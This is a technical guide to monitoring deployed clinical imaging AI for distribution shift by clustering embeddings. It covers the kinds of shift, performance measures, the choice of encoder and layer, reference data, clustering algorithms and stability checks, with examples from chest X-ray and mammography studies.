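# Detecting distribution shift in deployed clinical AI by clustering embeddings

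## Why deployed clinical models need watching, and what embeddings show

A clinical AI model takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a heart tracing, and returns a prediction for clinicians to use. Its developers fit it to past cases and check it on other past cases. Clinicians then use it for later patients, often in other hospitals. Distribution shift is any difference between the data the model now receives and the data used to build or validate it. One way to detect a shift is to cluster embeddings. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the embeddings of familiar cases into groups. A monitor raises an alarm when new cases fall outside those groups or when the share of cases in each group changes.

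Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray model on 200 images a day. The model estimates the probability of pneumonia for each image, and the likeliest cases move up the radiologists' queue. The hospital then starts using a new X-ray machine, whose images have slightly more contrast and smoother noise. The radiologists adjust within a morning, but nobody knows whether the model is still accurate. Checking this requires reliable labels (confirmation of which patients had pneumonia), which take weeks to arrive because they depend on laboratory results, later scans and follow-up visits.

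Even with instant labels, the hospital would need weeks to measure what share of pneumonia cases the model catches. If 5% of the patients have pneumonia, the hospital gets ten true cases a day. If the model should catch about 80% of them, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 true cases, or 25 days of perfect labelling.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* that scanners and imaging protocols can change an image's appearance substantially, and that a network trained on one scanner can do worse on another. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model on 115,973 past screens from the UK's National Health Service. The model would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests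 on images from one manufacturer's older machine, and 10.9% on images from the same manufacturer's newer machine. The two groups of women may have differed too, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. The team needed 39 months of follow-up to learn which women had cancer, long enough to include cancers that surfaced between screening rounds or at the next one.

A hospital's images can also change without the hospital buying anything. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 UK machines and documents a range of image-processing versions and settings, as well as changes in software versions over time. The auditors did not measure how this variation affects any AI model.

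The number of products exposed to such changes is growing fast. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list, of which 1,230 (about 76%) are in radiology. The FDA authorised 6 of the listed devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the total comes from the update of 4 September 2026, which includes decisions up to 29 June, and the FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

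An authorised device is not necessarily in use, though. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), which puts radiology's share at the same 76% for December 2025, describes clinical adoption as slow. According to the brief, hospitals mostly check the radiology models they do use by having staff review a small number of past cases labelled by hand. Hospitals also cannot rely much on evidence from before the purchase. Lunde (2026) reviewed the 1,357 AI devices cleared by 5 December 2025 and found only three whose evaluations had looked at outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

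### Three kinds of shift, and which of them show without labels

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, where X is the input (here, the image) and Y is the truth about the patient (here, whether they have pneumonia).

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs: P(X) changes, while P(Y|X), the chance of disease given a particular input, stays put. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, give a case from hospital records. They studied a model that predicts death in hospital from laboratory tests and other data at seven Toronto hospitals. At one of them, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). The team's detector picked up both changes, and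 the model got worse at ranking patients by risk in several diagnostic groups, respiratory disease among them. An upgrade of a third test, troponin, at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift at all. (Their detector was a two-sample test, a statistical comparison of two batches of cases, applied to a model's outputs. It did not cluster embeddings.)

The new X-ray machine also causes covariate shift in this broad sense, but it fits the formula badly because P(Y|X) may change too. A grey haze that meant fluid on the old machine may result from ordinary image processing on the new one. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this kind of change acquisition shift, because the patients' anatomy is the same as before and only the way the machine images it has changed.

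Prevalence shift is a change in how common each condition is, P(Y), without a change in how each condition looks, P(X|Y). Guan and colleagues use the example of a sepsis model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The model will underestimate risk at the second hospital. The prior odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by the same factor. Findings that meant a 20% risk at the first hospital therefore mean a risk of about 36% at the second.

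Concept shift is a change in what a given input implies about the patient, so P(Y|X) changes even if P(X) does not. Guan and colleagues cite new clinical guidelines, under which the same findings lead to a different diagnosis. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. People with milder illness stayed away from hospital, admissions shifted towards sicker patients, and models that forecast hospital occupancy performed worse. The inputs also changed in this case, as they probably do in most concept shifts.

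(Some researchers keep the word "drift" for shifts over time within one setting. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* follows that usage, with 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged.)

A monitor without labels has a pile of X and no Y. It can therefore estimate P(X) and nothing else directly. Prevalence shift leaves a trace in P(X), because the inputs are a mixture:

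P(X) = P(X | disease) × P(disease) + P(X | no disease) × P(no disease)

If pneumonia rises from 5% of the hospital's patients to 15%, about 30 images a day will look like pneumonia instead of 10. The same increase would appear if the new machine made 20 healthy pairs of lungs a day look hazy. Attributing the increase to an outbreak requires assuming that each condition still looks the way it used to, and the images alone cannot confirm that. A pure concept shift does not change the images at all. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia overnight, Tuesday's images will look just like Monday's, even though the right answers have changed.

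### What an embedding is and what clusters add

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly. If a patient stands two centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel changes, even though nothing of medical interest has. An encoder, which is a neural network or part of one, replaces the pixels with a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. The two public chest X-ray classifiers used in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) are typical. Each takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers just before its final layer. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so each image becomes a point and we can measure the distance between any two images.

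Similar images tend to lie close together because of how the network learns. For each finding, the final layer only multiplies the 1,024 numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. That sum can separate enlarged hearts from normal ones, for example, only if the earlier layers place them on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so training pushes those layers to do so. Differences that never helped with the task, such as a small sideways shift in the patient's position, tend to shrink. "Similar" therefore means similar in the respects the encoder learned to preserve, which may not be the ones a clinician cares about.

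The assumptions that points form clusters and that points in the same cluster share a diagnosis don't always hold. Castro and colleagues state them for learning from unlabelled images: similar images probably have similar labels and form dense clusters separated by sparser regions. They conjecture that these assumptions hold more often when the disease causes the image's appearance, as with a biopsy-confirmed cancer, than when the label is derived from the image, as with a radiologist's hand-drawn outline.

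A clustering algorithm finds those clumps in a reference set, the familiar cases that the monitor compares new ones against. A hospital's chest X-rays might include standing patients, bedside images of people too ill to stand, patients with pacemakers, and children. The average of all these images may fall in a region that contains no real X-rays, so distance from it is a crude measure of how unusual a case is. Clustering gives each kind its own average point, called a centroid, and lets the monitor compute two measures. The novelty score of a case rises with its distance from the reference clusters, and cluster occupancy is the share of cases that fall in each cluster. Suppose 120 of the hospital's 200 daily images normally fall in the standing cluster and 60 in the bedside cluster. On a day when 90 fall in each, no single image is unusual, but the change in occupancy shows that the hospital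 is receiving sicker patients or has moved its bedside machine to a new ward.

A flag marks one unusual case, and an alarm means that the stream of cases has changed. Either can happen without the other. If a technician sends a hand X-ray to the chest model, the monitor should flag that image, but the other 199 are fine. Guan and colleagues similarly distinguish anomalies, where a single bad input can immediately produce a confident wrong answer, from shifts, which usually reduce performance gradually. Suppose instead that the new X-ray machine moves every embedding by half a standard deviation in one direction. Hardly any single image will look odd, so a monitor that only inspects cases one at a time could miss the change. But the average of 200 independent images varies about 14 times less than one image does (14 is roughly the square root of 200), so the day's average lands about seven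 of its own standard deviations from its old position.

### Measures of performance, and three separate questions

Whether a shift matters depends on how it affects the model's performance, which can be measured in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model marks positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it marks negative. Positive predictive value is the share of patients marked positive who have the disease. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.8 have the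 disease.

These can move in different directions at once. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial model with one decision threshold to 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three makes of machine.

| Machine | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share marked suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 23.5% |
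| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 22.7% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 5.0% |

The model gave Philips images much lower scores, and adjusting for the women's age and breast density did not remove the gap. Calculated from the study's counts, positive predictive value was about 8% on the Philips machine and 2.4% on the Siemens. A screening programme that monitored only positive predictive value would have picked Philips as the model's best machine, even though the model missed a third of the cancers on it. (The Philips group contained just 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%.) AUROC can also mislead. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a single-hospital study of deaths after surgery, the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity worsened drastically during the pandemic while AUROC barely changed,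 at least for one type of model.

Checking whether something has gone wrong with a deployed model means asking whether the data has changed, whether the model's output has changed, and whether its performance has worsened. Badea and colleagues separated these experimentally in chest X-ray models and treat them as distinct things to measure, since a change in one does not imply a change in the next. Clustered embeddings help answer the first question. The second requires only the model's predictions, while the third, strictly, requires labels.

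Kelly and colleagues encountered all three when they ran their mammography model silently at 12 London screening sites, with no effect on the women's care. They had set its decision threshold using data from 2016 but deployed it in 2023. After about two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team could tell from these rates, without any cancer diagnoses, that the output was off, and they raised the threshold. When the labels came in, AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the old data, so the model still ranked women as well as before. But its specificity at the original threshold had dropped, and in real use healthy women would have been called back for unnecessary tests.

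## Choose the embedding and the reference data

The encoder is the first choice to make because clustering cannot recover differences that the encoder has discarded. A hospital can take embeddings from the late layers of the deployed model or run the same images through a separate encoder. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as matching two altered copies of the same image. A medical foundation model is a large encoder trained on a broad collection of medical images, often paired with text, for others to reuse.

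| Source of embeddings | Tends to keep | Tends to discard | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model's late layers | Features that separate the diagnoses it predicts | Differences that don't affect those diagnoses | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Autoencoder trained locally | Large structures and overall brightness | Fine texture | Local images and the means to train a network |
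| Self-supervised encoder | Features that distinguish one image from another | Whatever its training varied at random | Local images; public encoders exist |
| Medical foundation model | Broad anatomy and disease, often the site of origin | Small, faint lesions | Local images and enough computing power to run it |

### Compare the four sources

A large advantage of using the deployed model's own embedding is that any change in the input that alters the prediction must also alter the embedding, because the final layer computes the prediction from the embedding alone. Sjögren and Trygg (2021) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* that a separate detector may not capture the variation that makes the predictive model fail. Their method needs access to the network's internal layers and samples of its training data, but a hospital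 that buys a commercial model may get neither.

The disadvantage is that the model's embedding can miss changes that have little to do with its task. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) altered the mix of patients, scanners or diseases in batches of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, then compared each batch with a reference set using two-sample tests rather than clustering. When the share of women in one chest X-ray dataset fell from 44% to 25%, the pneumonia model's own encoder missed the change even in large batches. Self-supervised encoders caught an average of 85% of changes in the sex ratio with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The missed change matters only if the pneumonia model works better for one sex than the other.

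The self-supervised encoders in that study used SimCLR, a method that randomly crops and recolours each image twice, then trains the network to give the two copies similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. An encoder trained this way learns to ignore whatever the procedure varied. If the procedure varied contrast, the encoder may partly ignore a change in contrast when our hospital installs its new X-ray machine, so it is worth looking up which alterations the developers used. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs did about as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital can try a public encoder before training its own. Other self-supervised methods hide parts of a scan and predict them from the rest. *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (Drexel, Kainz and colleagues, 2026) found that this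 kind of prediction preserves recurring anatomy better than scattered disease.

Autoencoders need no labels either, but their compression is cruder. As *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* explains, a narrow bottleneck discards normal detail and produces blurred reconstructions, while a wider one may reproduce abnormalities too. The second problem matters mainly to monitors that look for images the autoencoder redraws badly. A monitor that clusters the compressed numbers suffers more from the first, because detail lost in the bottleneck never reaches the clusters. (MMC+, a monitoring system for medical imaging, has replaced its autoencoder with a foundation model.)

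*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares five foundation models that accept chest X-rays, with embeddings of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Whole-image embeddings from such models can lose small findings, though. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, found that five foundation-model encoders kept tiny, faint changes in the embeddings of individual image patches but mostly lost them in the whole-image embedding.

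Foundation models can also keep a lot of information about where an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on microscope images of tissue. For every image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its medical centre. Only one model scored above 1, with a score of 1.2. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from another model's embeddings with 99% accuracy. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues found none fully robust to differences between medical centres.

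Organising images by scanner is a defect in an encoder used for diagnosis, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to train it out of ten models. In monitoring, an encoder with this defect will react strongly to a new scanner, even one that doesn't harm the deployed model. A more robust encoder will raise fewer such false alarms, but it may miss a scanner change that does harm the deployed model, which may be less robust than the encoder.

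If the vendor exposes only the final output, the hospital should record that output and also run a separate encoder on its own copies of the images. With batches of 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner shifts from the outputs, but at least 80% from embeddings, except when the encoder had random weights. For prevalence shift, outputs worked better than every embedding. Testing both together detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images. However, a separate encoder can show only that the images have changed, not whether the change affects the vendor's model.

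A hospital can compare candidate encoders before it commits to one. *REFORM-3D* (2026), a framework for evaluating encoders of 3D scans, resamples the same scan at two voxel spacings (the distance between its measured points) and calculates how far the embedding moves:

drift = 1 − cos(z₁, z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two embeddings, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Our hospital could take a few hundred images from the old machine, add a little contrast and smooth the noise. It could then compare the drift with the typical distance between two patients. If the drift is 0.02 and two patients are typically 0.30 apart, few individual images will look unusual. Drift doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether the day's average will move too.

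### Choose the layer

A network produces a possible embedding after every layer, and most studies of distance-based detection use the last one before the prediction. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested that habit on chest X-rays. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how much the group varies in each direction. Their score for an image with embedding z is its distance to the nearest diagnosis:

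D(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In this formula, μ_c is the average embedding of the training images with diagnosis c, and Σ_c is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The groups are known diagnoses, so the study did not test clusters found by an algorithm.

The researchers first trained ResNet18, a fairly small image network, to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs. They held back 10% of the images, pasted a grey square at a random position on each, and measured D after every operation in the network. The squares covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and detection worked better at earlier layers and poorly at the last hidden layer. The best depth for detecting a white ring was different from the best depth for the square. The researchers also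 tried a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, but the weights that worked best for one artefact made detection of the other worse.

Pasted shapes are artificial, so the researchers also hand-labelled pacemakers and other devices in half of the frontal X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They trained networks on patients without devices to detect fluid around the lungs, then tested whether D could identify patients with pacemakers. In a second experiment, they trained on men and tested on women. The AUROC values below measure how well D separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

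| Unfamiliar images | Network | Last hidden layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

The last hidden layer was barely better than chance in all four cases. The right-hand column is an upper bound, since the team picked those layers after seeing which worked. ResNet18 detected pacemakers best in the deepest quarter of the network (after operation 51) and women slightly earlier (after operation 44), so earlier layers are not always better.

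Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths. They split the network into four groups of consecutive layers, standardised and summed the distances within each group to make a detector, and flagged an image if any of the four detectors did. For ResNet18 this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.4% across the two tasks, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They tuned the thresholds on the same kinds of unfamiliar image they tested on, so a hospital should expect lower accuracy on a shift nobody anticipated. Extra detectors can also raise more false alarms. If each of four flags 1% of ordinary images, together they may flag up to 4%.

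A hospital that can access its model's layers could apply the same idea by clustering two embeddings separately, one from the middle of the network and one from just before the last hidden layer. I don't know of any study that has tested this with clusters.

### Preprocess the embeddings

Distances depend on how embeddings are scaled, and the simplest adjustment is to divide each embedding by its length. When an encoder produces much longer vectors for some images than for others, Mahalanobis distance partly measures length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that images with short vectors tended to be scored as familiar regardless of content. Plain black images, for example, have short vectors because they produce little activity in the network.

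Normalising embeddings to the same length reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 encoders of everyday photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. The share rose for three encoders, two of which already produced vectors of fairly even length. The gain may not carry over to X-rays, but normalisation is easy to test. Because it discards the vectors' original lengths, a monitor might record them separately in case a faulty X-ray detector starts producing blank images.

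Whitening rescales the embedding so that the reference cases vary equally in every direction. Ordinary distance in the whitened space is the same as Mahalanobis distance in the original one. Suppose the reference cases have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A move of 0.5 along the second is small in raw units but amounts to five standard deviations after whitening. If that direction contains only noise, whitening magnifies the noise. Whitening also requires many reference images. The covariance matrix of a 1,024-number embedding has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate, and with 1,024 or fewer images it lacks the inverse that whitening needs.

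Reducing the number of dimensions first makes the estimate manageable. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the reference cases vary most and keeps only those. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on networks that outline the liver in scans. For one MRI network, Mahalanobis distance on the raw features identified badly outlined scans no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while using 256 principal components raised the AUROC to 0.93. On CT scans, PCA reached only 0.56 and the best alternative reached 0.68. The best number of components ranged from 8 to 256 among the MRI networks, and the team chose it using the test scans, so these figures are probably optimistic.

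A hospital without examples of future failures needs another way to choose. Sjögren and Trygg keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, and Roschewitz and colleagues simply used 32. Either way, PCA keeps the directions in which familiar images vary, and a new artefact may lie in one of the others. Sjögren and Trygg turn that into a detector by measuring how much of the embedding the retained components fail to reproduce:

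r = ‖z − VVᵀz‖

The columns of V are the retained directions. A cluster monitor that uses PCA should also calculate r, because otherwise an image could move far in a discarded direction without changing its distance to any centroid.

The hospital should fit these adjustments once, on the reference cases, and then freeze them. If it refitted PCA every week, the new machine's images would gradually change what counts as normal.

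### Choose what counts as familiar

The reference set can come from the model's training data, its validation data, or a period of local use when the model performed acceptably. Training data represents what the model learned from, but vendors may not share it, and a network can embed images it trained on differently from new ones. Validation data is new to the network, and the model's performance on it is known. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their reference sets from validation data, and they advise using a small set that represents the data on which the model was validated. However, training and validation data may both look quite different from the local hospital's data, in which case the monitor will raise an alarm every day from the start.

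Using reference data from a local period fixes this but can build existing problems into the baseline. If the model has missed pneumonia on one machine since installation, a local reference set will make that machine's images look normal. I would use local data for daily monitoring after checking its labels and, if the vendor will provide any validation data, comparing the two sets once.

Roschewitz and colleagues identified most shifts in batches of 500 images using at most 2,000 reference images. Our hospital collects 2,000 images in ten days, but rare groups need more. If 1% of the images show children, a reference set of that size contains only 20 images of children, too few to describe a cluster. The hospital can add images of children from earlier periods, provided it excludes them when calculating normal cluster occupancy. A group left out of the data will be unfamiliar to the model.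 In the experiment by Anthony and Kamnitsas, pacemakers were unfamiliar because the team had removed every patient with a device from the training data.

Ten days of reference data also cover only one season. A reference set from July contains few winter chest infections, so an ordinary January could look like a shift. A full year avoids this, but it contains only one winter, so an unusually bad flu season may still raise an alarm.

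Multiple images from the same patient make a reference set look larger than it is. Woodland and colleagues found six scans with conspicuously high scores, all from one patient with a large tumour and missing parts of the liver. If each patient contributes m images whose scores have correlation ρ, then n images are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With six images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 600 images are equivalent to about 171 independent ones. In mammography, Roschewitz and colleagues dealt with this by keeping one exam per patient and always sampling its four images together.

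Poor images also get into reference sets. In Woodland and colleagues' training data, 26 scans from one source lay well outside the main group, and a physician judged them to be low-resolution. A hospital should inspect such outliers and any group on which the model does badly, and remove the groups that fail. It shouldn't remove every image the model got wrong. Some missed pneumonias look ordinary, and deleting them would barely change the clusters but would make the hospital's baseline performance look better than it was.

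### Build the reference set for the X-ray hospital

Suppose the vendor of our hospital's pneumonia model exposes only the final probability. The hospital records that probability and gets embeddings by running a public self-supervised encoder on the images. Once the labels have come in, it uses the 72,800 images from the 52 weeks before the new machine arrived as its reference set. Each quarter contains about 900 pneumonia cases, enough to measure sensitivity to within roughly three percentage points. Sensitivity stays near 80% all year, but the model catches only 18 of 36 cases on one old bedside unit that takes two images a day. The hospital removes that unit's images from the reference set and warns the radiologists about the unit without waiting for a monitor alert.

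The hospital must divide the remaining 72,000 or so images because scores on the cases used to fit a monitor can be very different from scores on new cases. Using the raw features of one MRI network, Woodland and colleagues measured an average distance of about 1,200 for the 337 scans used for fitting and about 1.5 billion for new scans, including those the network outlined well. The new scans came from a different hospital, which may explain part of the gap, but 337 scans were also far too few for so many dimensions. A threshold based on the distances of the fitted scans would have flagged every new patient.

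The hospital therefore gives each week in a repeating four-week cycle a fixed use, so that each set covers every season:

| Week of the cycle | Use | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting thresholds | 91 days, about 18,000 images |
| 2 and 4 | Fitting PCA and clusters | 182 days, about 36,000 images |
| 3 | Testing | 91 days, about 18,000 images |

The hospital needs whole days of images, including weekends, to set thresholds and run tests, because the monitor will compare one day's images at a time. Fitting doesn't require whole days, so the hospital can remove from the fitting weeks anyone who also appears in a threshold or test week, then keep one random image for each remaining patient. A fitting week always separates a threshold week from a test week, so only patients with images taken more than a week apart can appear in both.

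Keeping only one image per patient underrepresents bedside patients, who often have an X-ray every day. Suppose 60 of a normal day's 200 images are bedside images. If each bedside patient has four images and everyone else has one, keeping one per patient leaves 15 bedside images out of 155, which cuts their share from 30% to about 10%. The hospital should use this reduced set only to locate the clusters, and calculate normal occupancy from the complete days in the threshold weeks.

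Nobody should look at the test weeks until the encoder, clusters and thresholds are final. If the team changes a threshold after seeing the test results, those weeks become threshold data, and the team needs new weeks for testing. Images from the new machine should stay out of all three sets until labels show that the model works on them.

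## Build the clusters and score each new case

Suppose our hospital has kept one fitting image per patient, leaving 25,000, and has scaled each image's embedding to unit length and reduced it to 32 principal components. A clustering algorithm groups these points into a few clusters, and the monitor then measures how far each new image lies from the nearest cluster.

### Choose a clustering algorithm

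K-means is the simplest common choice. It has four steps:

1. Choose the number of clusters, K, and pick K starting centroids.
2. Assign every image to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the images assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between images and centroids, or leaves it unchanged:

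J = sum over i of (min over k of ‖z_i − μ_k‖²)

Here z_i is the embedding of image i and μ_k is the centroid of cluster k. The result depends on the starting centroids, and a poor start can leave two centroids sharing one group while a third covers two groups. *Data-driven cluster analysis identifies three clinical phenotypes in hemodialysis patients* used k-means++, a common remedy that spreads the starting centroids apart.

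K-means works best when the clusters are round and about equally wide, because the boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centroids. It may also split a large group before it separates a small one. For example, the hospital's images of standing adults could end up in three clusters while its 250 images of children share one with images of small adults.

K-means assigns every image to a cluster, even outliers, and each image affects its cluster's centroid. If 99 images lie at one point and another lies 50 units away, the centroid moves by half a unit. The dialysis study first ran a separate outlier detector and removed 64 patients, about 5%. The researchers had set that percentage in advance, so the detector would have removed a similar share from clean data. A hospital that did the same could discard many of its images of children as outliers.

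A Gaussian mixture treats the embeddings as draws from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with density

p(z) = sum over k of π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the share of images in cloud k, and N is the normal density with centre μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The fitting procedure, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that image i came from cloud k:

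r_ik = π_k N(z_i; μ_k, Σ_k) / p(z_i)

It then recalculates each cloud's share, centre and covariance, weighting each image by these probabilities. The clouds can be stretched, tilted and different in size, so a mixture can fit groups that k-means would divide poorly.

The monitor should identify outliers by density or distance and ignore the membership probabilities r_ik, which add up to 1 for every image, however strange it is. A hand X-ray may have a 99% probability of belonging to the bedside cloud just because the other clouds are even farther away, but its density p(z) will be very low. A cloud can also shrink onto a single odd image, where its density grows without limit, unless the hospital sets a minimum variance. Mixture models don't always work well on large problems. Müller and Hein wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet got them to work as add-on detectors for networks trained on ImageNet,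 a collection of over a million everyday photographs.

Density-based clustering groups images that lie in crowded regions separated by sparse ones. DBSCAN, an early version, requires a radius and a minimum count. An image with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Neighbouring core points belong to the same cluster, and images with no core point within the radius are noise. One radius rarely suits every group, since a radius small enough for tightly packed standing X-rays may leave the looser bedside images classed as noise. *Outliers and anomalies in training and testing datasets for AI-powered morphometry* used DBSCAN on spleen measurements from CT scans and describes it as suited to clusters of similar density and in need of careful manual settings.

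HDBSCAN replaces the fixed radius with a measure of local density:

1. For each image, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. This is its core distance.
2. Redefine the distance between images a and b as max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)), which moves images in sparse regions away from everything else.
3. Link all the images into a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then cut the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree splits into smaller and denser groups.
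4. Ignore groups below a minimum size, keep the groups that persist over the widest range of densities, and label the remaining images as noise.

The clusters can have any shape, and nobody has to choose K. The noise label can be useful too. *Retrospective analysis of machine service logs and EPID‐based linac QA* ran DBSCAN on quality-control measurements from radiotherapy machines, and the measurements it labelled as noise often fell close to recorded repairs or calibrations. (These were direct measurements of the beam and involved no embeddings.)

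Density-based clusters are awkward for scoring new cases, however. The average of a crescent-shaped cluster may lie in the empty space inside the crescent, so distance from it is a poor measure of whether a new case fits the cluster. The minimum cluster size determines which rare groups get their own cluster. With a minimum of 300, the hospital's 250 images of children would be labeled noise or join a larger cluster. *A Dynamic Framework for Semantic Grouping of Common Data Elements* (2025), which clustered embeddings of the standard data fields used in biomedical research, tried minimum sizes from 5 to 500. I would use HDBSCAN to look for odd images in the reference set, and k-means or a mixture for the monitor.

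### Choose the number of clusters

The best achievable J falls as K rises and reaches zero when every image has its own cluster, so it can't determine K. A popular alternative is the silhouette, which for one image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, the silhouette is 0.6. A value near 0 puts the image on a border, and a negative value means that it lies closer to another cluster than to its own. People usually average s over all the images and pick the K with the highest average. The Davies–Bouldin index, for which lower is better, instead compares the spread of the clusters with the distances between their centroids.

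Neither measure tests whether the clusters detect anything. *Cross-Plant Few-Shot Attack Recognition and Detection in Industrial Control Systems* used the silhouette to choose the number of clusters for normal data from an industrial plant, which gave 7.6 clusters on average. Distance to the nearest cluster centre then separated attacks from normal operation with an AUROC of 0.519, close to chance. Distance to the nearest individual cases did far better on the same embeddings.

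*Automated Screening of Precancerous Cervical Cells Through Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* used four clusters because about four groups were visible in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together. But both t-SNE plots and clustering algorithms can show clumps in data that has none. *Dissecting stellar populations with manifold learning I* (2025) checked for false clusters by running its whole HDBSCAN procedure on 1,000 random datasets containing only noise.

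Our hospital could run a similar check by shuffling the values of each of the 32 components separately across our images, which destroys most of the grouping but keeps each component's spread. If the silhouette score is 0.12 on the real data and 0.11 on the shuffled data, the clusters are probably arbitrary divisions of one continuous cloud of points. We could still use them as bins for counting cases, but we shouldn't treat them as kinds of patient.

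A Dirichlet process mixture determines the number of clusters during fitting. It starts with more clusters than the data should need, and the unnecessary ones' shares of the data shrink towards zero. In *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025) started with 500 clusters and ended with roughly 120 to 150. They clustered small patches of scans, 1,024 per image, so a hospital that clusters whole images will probably need far fewer clusters.

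The number of daily cases limits how many clusters are practical. With 50 clusters, our hospital's 200 daily images would average four per cluster, and the daily counts would vary a lot by chance. With ten clusters, the average would be 20. The smallest cluster also has to contain enough reference images to show how much its members normally vary.

### Check that the clusters are stable

The simplest stability check is to repeat the clustering with 20 random seeds and compare the results using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when two clusterings group the images identically and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. If it averages 0.95 with eight clusters and 0.60 with 16, the extra clusters probably depend on where the centroids started.

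To test whether the clusters depend on particular patients, which changing the seed doesn't do, the hospital could cluster the images from week 2 of each cycle, cluster those from week 4 separately, and use both sets of centroids to assign the same images. It should also compare the novelty scores. Two runs may divide a crowded region differently and still place the same images far from every cluster, so the flags can be stable even when the occupancies change.

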